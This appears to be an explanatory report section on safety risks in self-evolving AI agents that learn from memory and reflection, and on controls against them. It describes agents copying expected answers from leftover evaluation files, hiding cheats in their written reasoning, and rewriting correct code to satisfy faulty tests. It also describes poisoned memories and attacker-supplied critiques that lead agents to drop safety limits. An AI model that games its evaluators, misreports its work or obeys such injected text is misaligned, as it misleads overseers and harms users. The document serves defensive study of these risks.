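Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, investigated the cause. They let agents build up memories from harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful ones. To check that a longer context was not to blame, they also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often each agent carried out the harmful request, in percent:

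| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra text made little difference, so the content of the memories must account for most of the increase. A memory of a successful task records how to complete it but rarely when to stop. The agent became less safe as it retrieved more of these memories for each task.

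Part of the increase reflects greater skill rather than less caution. In a second set of tests, with simulated household tasks, the researchers read the cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. In 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. In these cases, the agent had apparently been safe before only because its output was in the wrong format.

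### Text from outsiders that stays

Memory can also preserve text from an untrusted source. If a comment on Marlow's invoice states a false rule about where to send account statements, the assistant might save the rule in its notes. A week later, the note enters the context as the firm's own. Nothing shows that it came from a customer, so a guard that checks the new attempt has no basis for flagging it.

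Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, argue that most safeguards have this weakness because they start afresh with each attempt, while the agent's memory does not. They also show how small failure rates build up. If a safeguard stops 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ attacks succeeds is

$1 - 0.95^N$

This probability exceeds one half after 14 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. They may not be, because an agent that resists an attack once may resist it every time.

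Their system, LoopHarness, keeps a safety record from one attempt to the next. It stores rejected requests, the trust level of each memory and a count of risky actions that can't be undone. Code can lower a memory's trust level automatically, but only a signed authorisation can raise it. They tested the system in 1,000 simulated attacks, most of which broke a rule that can be checked only with information from earlier attempts. The attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness and 88.4% to 97.6% against simpler set-ups. The agent still completed 96.9% of the matching harmless tasks.

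One group of attacks used corrupted memory, in which text from an untrusted source gained the status of a trusted policy. None of these attacks succeeded against the full system, but 96.0% succeeded when Wu and colleagues removed only the memory check.

The test favours LoopHarness, because each group of attacks broke a rule that one of its parts enforces, and the simpler systems mostly lacked the information to detect the violations. In a separate test, where the attacks left evidence within a single attempt, an ordinary set of safeguards let through at most 6.2% of them and LoopHarness let through none. The results support keeping a safety record, but they don't show that agents without one fail nine times out of ten in practice.

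### Where Reflexion allows a control

Reflexion creates five control points that a single attempt does not have. The firm could use them like this:

| Control point | What the firm could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Store the payment records where the assistant can't change them, and count complaints and false statements as failures | An offended customer leaves without complaining |
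| Reflection | Have an employee read each lesson before the harness stores it | A harmful lesson sounds reasonable |
| Memory | Record the source and date of each lesson, remove old ones and let employees delete any | A recent lesson from a trusted source is wrong |
| Retries | Send each customer at most two reminders, then hand the case to a person | The first reminder does the harm |
| Reset | Rehearse on copied data before sending anything | A rehearsal can't show how Marlow would react |

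Researchers have tested some of these controls, but the evidence is uneven.

### Controls on the evaluator

An agent with access to its evaluator may copy the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early runs in which agents opened files left over from previous evaluations, found the expected answer for the current case and submitted it word for word. These runs scored 100% on all six sets of tests, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Keeping such files outside the agent's workspace is easy and removes this shortcut.

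Hidden tests are useful for the same reason, as long as they stay hidden. If a developer shows the agent one so that it can fix the failure, the agent can fit its program to that test too. *SpecBench* added harder tests to the visible set, which cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. More thorough tests seem to help when the agent can do the work and lacks only the right signal.

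*EvilGenie* (2025) combines hidden tests, model judges, a check for edited test files and human review to detect cheating. According to *SpecBench*, *EvilGenie* found that the model judges detected cheating better than the hidden tests did.

Developers should also test a model judge on cases that they didn't use to set it up. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the researchers adjusted a judge's instructions on 15 sets of files until it agreed with people 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full collection of 54. The essay experiment also suggests giving the judge only the finished work, without its revision history.

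Wrong feedback can spoil good work even when an agent cannot cheat. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty tests that they could not edit. Even the latest models often changed correct programs to satisfy the tests. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced the problem but did not remove it. Reflexion's programming agent had the same problem with tests it wrote itself.

Scoring side effects follows naturally from the tweet experiment, but none of these studies measured how well it works. Any new score also becomes another target. If the firm counted complaints, the assistant might learn to send threats that leave customers too frightened to complain. A fixed rule against mentioning legal action would be safer than a penalty, because no number of payments could outweigh it.

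### Checking a lesson before storing it

A reflection is short and in plain language, so a person can review it more easily than a full trajectory, but it may not reveal the problem. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), agents submitted code that cheated, while their written reasoning left out the cheat or presented it as legitimate. The model could recognise the same methods as cheating but made excuses for them when judging its own actions. A reviewer who sees only a lesson about "firmer wording" might approve it, so the harness should also show the reminder that led to the lesson.

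An attacker may also supply the feedback behind a reflection. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, warn that a critique calling a plan too cautious could lead an agent to remove its own safety limits. They conclude that reflection alone does not guarantee safety and that a system must check where its critiques come from.

Reflection can nevertheless serve as a safety check. Wang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Driven Control for Trustworthy Code Agents*, have a model reflect on code before the agent commits to it, instead of after a failure:

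1. A model reads the code and labels it safe or unsafe.
2. If the label is "unsafe", the harness retrieves similar past repairs and, if it finds too few, written rules for secure coding.
3. The model uses these to identify the flaw and rewrite the code.
4. A filter and a compiler check the new version, and the harness stores it as an example if it passes.

They tested this on eight kinds of security-critical programming tasks. They report that the code became substantially more secure and mostly still worked, with little extra time or text. A separate program checked the code for flaws, so this result does not depend on the model's evaluation of its own work.

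Code that the first check labels safe enters the design's memory as a safe example without passing through the compiler. If the label is wrong, later repairs may copy the flaw. The method also relies on established rules for secure code, but the firm would have to write its own rules for reminders, such as never threatening an action that a manager has not approved.

### Controls on memory

The simplest control on memory is to instruct the agent. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, the coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In cases with handwritten memories, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

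A developer can also change what the memory contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added examples in which an agent had refused a harmful task. The agent then carried out fewer harmful requests, but also fewer harmless ones. Retrieving fewer memories at a time also reduced unsafe behaviour, though the agent may lose some of the benefit of its lessons.

Source labels have the strongest test result, from LoopHarness, although its attacks suited its defences. Expiry and deletion have less evidence. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend time limits on stored sensitive data, and Wibowo and Polyzos recommend secure deletion, but both proposals come from surveys of the field. Deletion is also hard to complete. An employee can remove the lesson about firmer wording, but other lessons may repeat it, and successful threats may remain in the memory as examples.

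A time limit that suits lessons can be dangerous for warnings. Wu and colleagues tested a risk score that started at 0.8 and lost 30% after each quiet attempt. The harness blocked a sensitive action while the score was at least 0.5. It blocked every attack after one quiet attempt, when the score was 0.56, but 97.0% of attacks succeeded after two, when the score was 0.39. When the score never fell, the harness kept blocking attacks. However, in a separate test on harmless work, the agent with the permanent warning did not complete its full list of tasks in any run. A warning should therefore last until someone with the authority to clear it has looked into the cause.

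### Limits on retries and rehearsals

A cap on retries limits how far an agent can drift. *SpecBench* measured the gap after each step and found that more steps did not reliably close it, and that the worst cases often got worse. Changing how the harness chose between versions did not solve this either. With Codex, keeping the best-scoring version produced the largest gap, but with OpenCode, a third coding agent, it produced a smaller gap than another method did. In the essay experiment, stopping GPT-3.5 one round earlier would have avoided the drop in quality, but the judge's scores would still have been too high.

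Qi and colleagues recommend rehearsing actions by running tools in a sandbox and simulating plans before carrying them out, and asking a person to confirm when the agent is unsure. These recommendations, too, come without measured results. A rehearsal would catch a reminder addressed to the wrong customer, but it could not show whether a threat would make Marlow pay or leave. An employee should therefore read any reminder whose wording the firm has not already approved.
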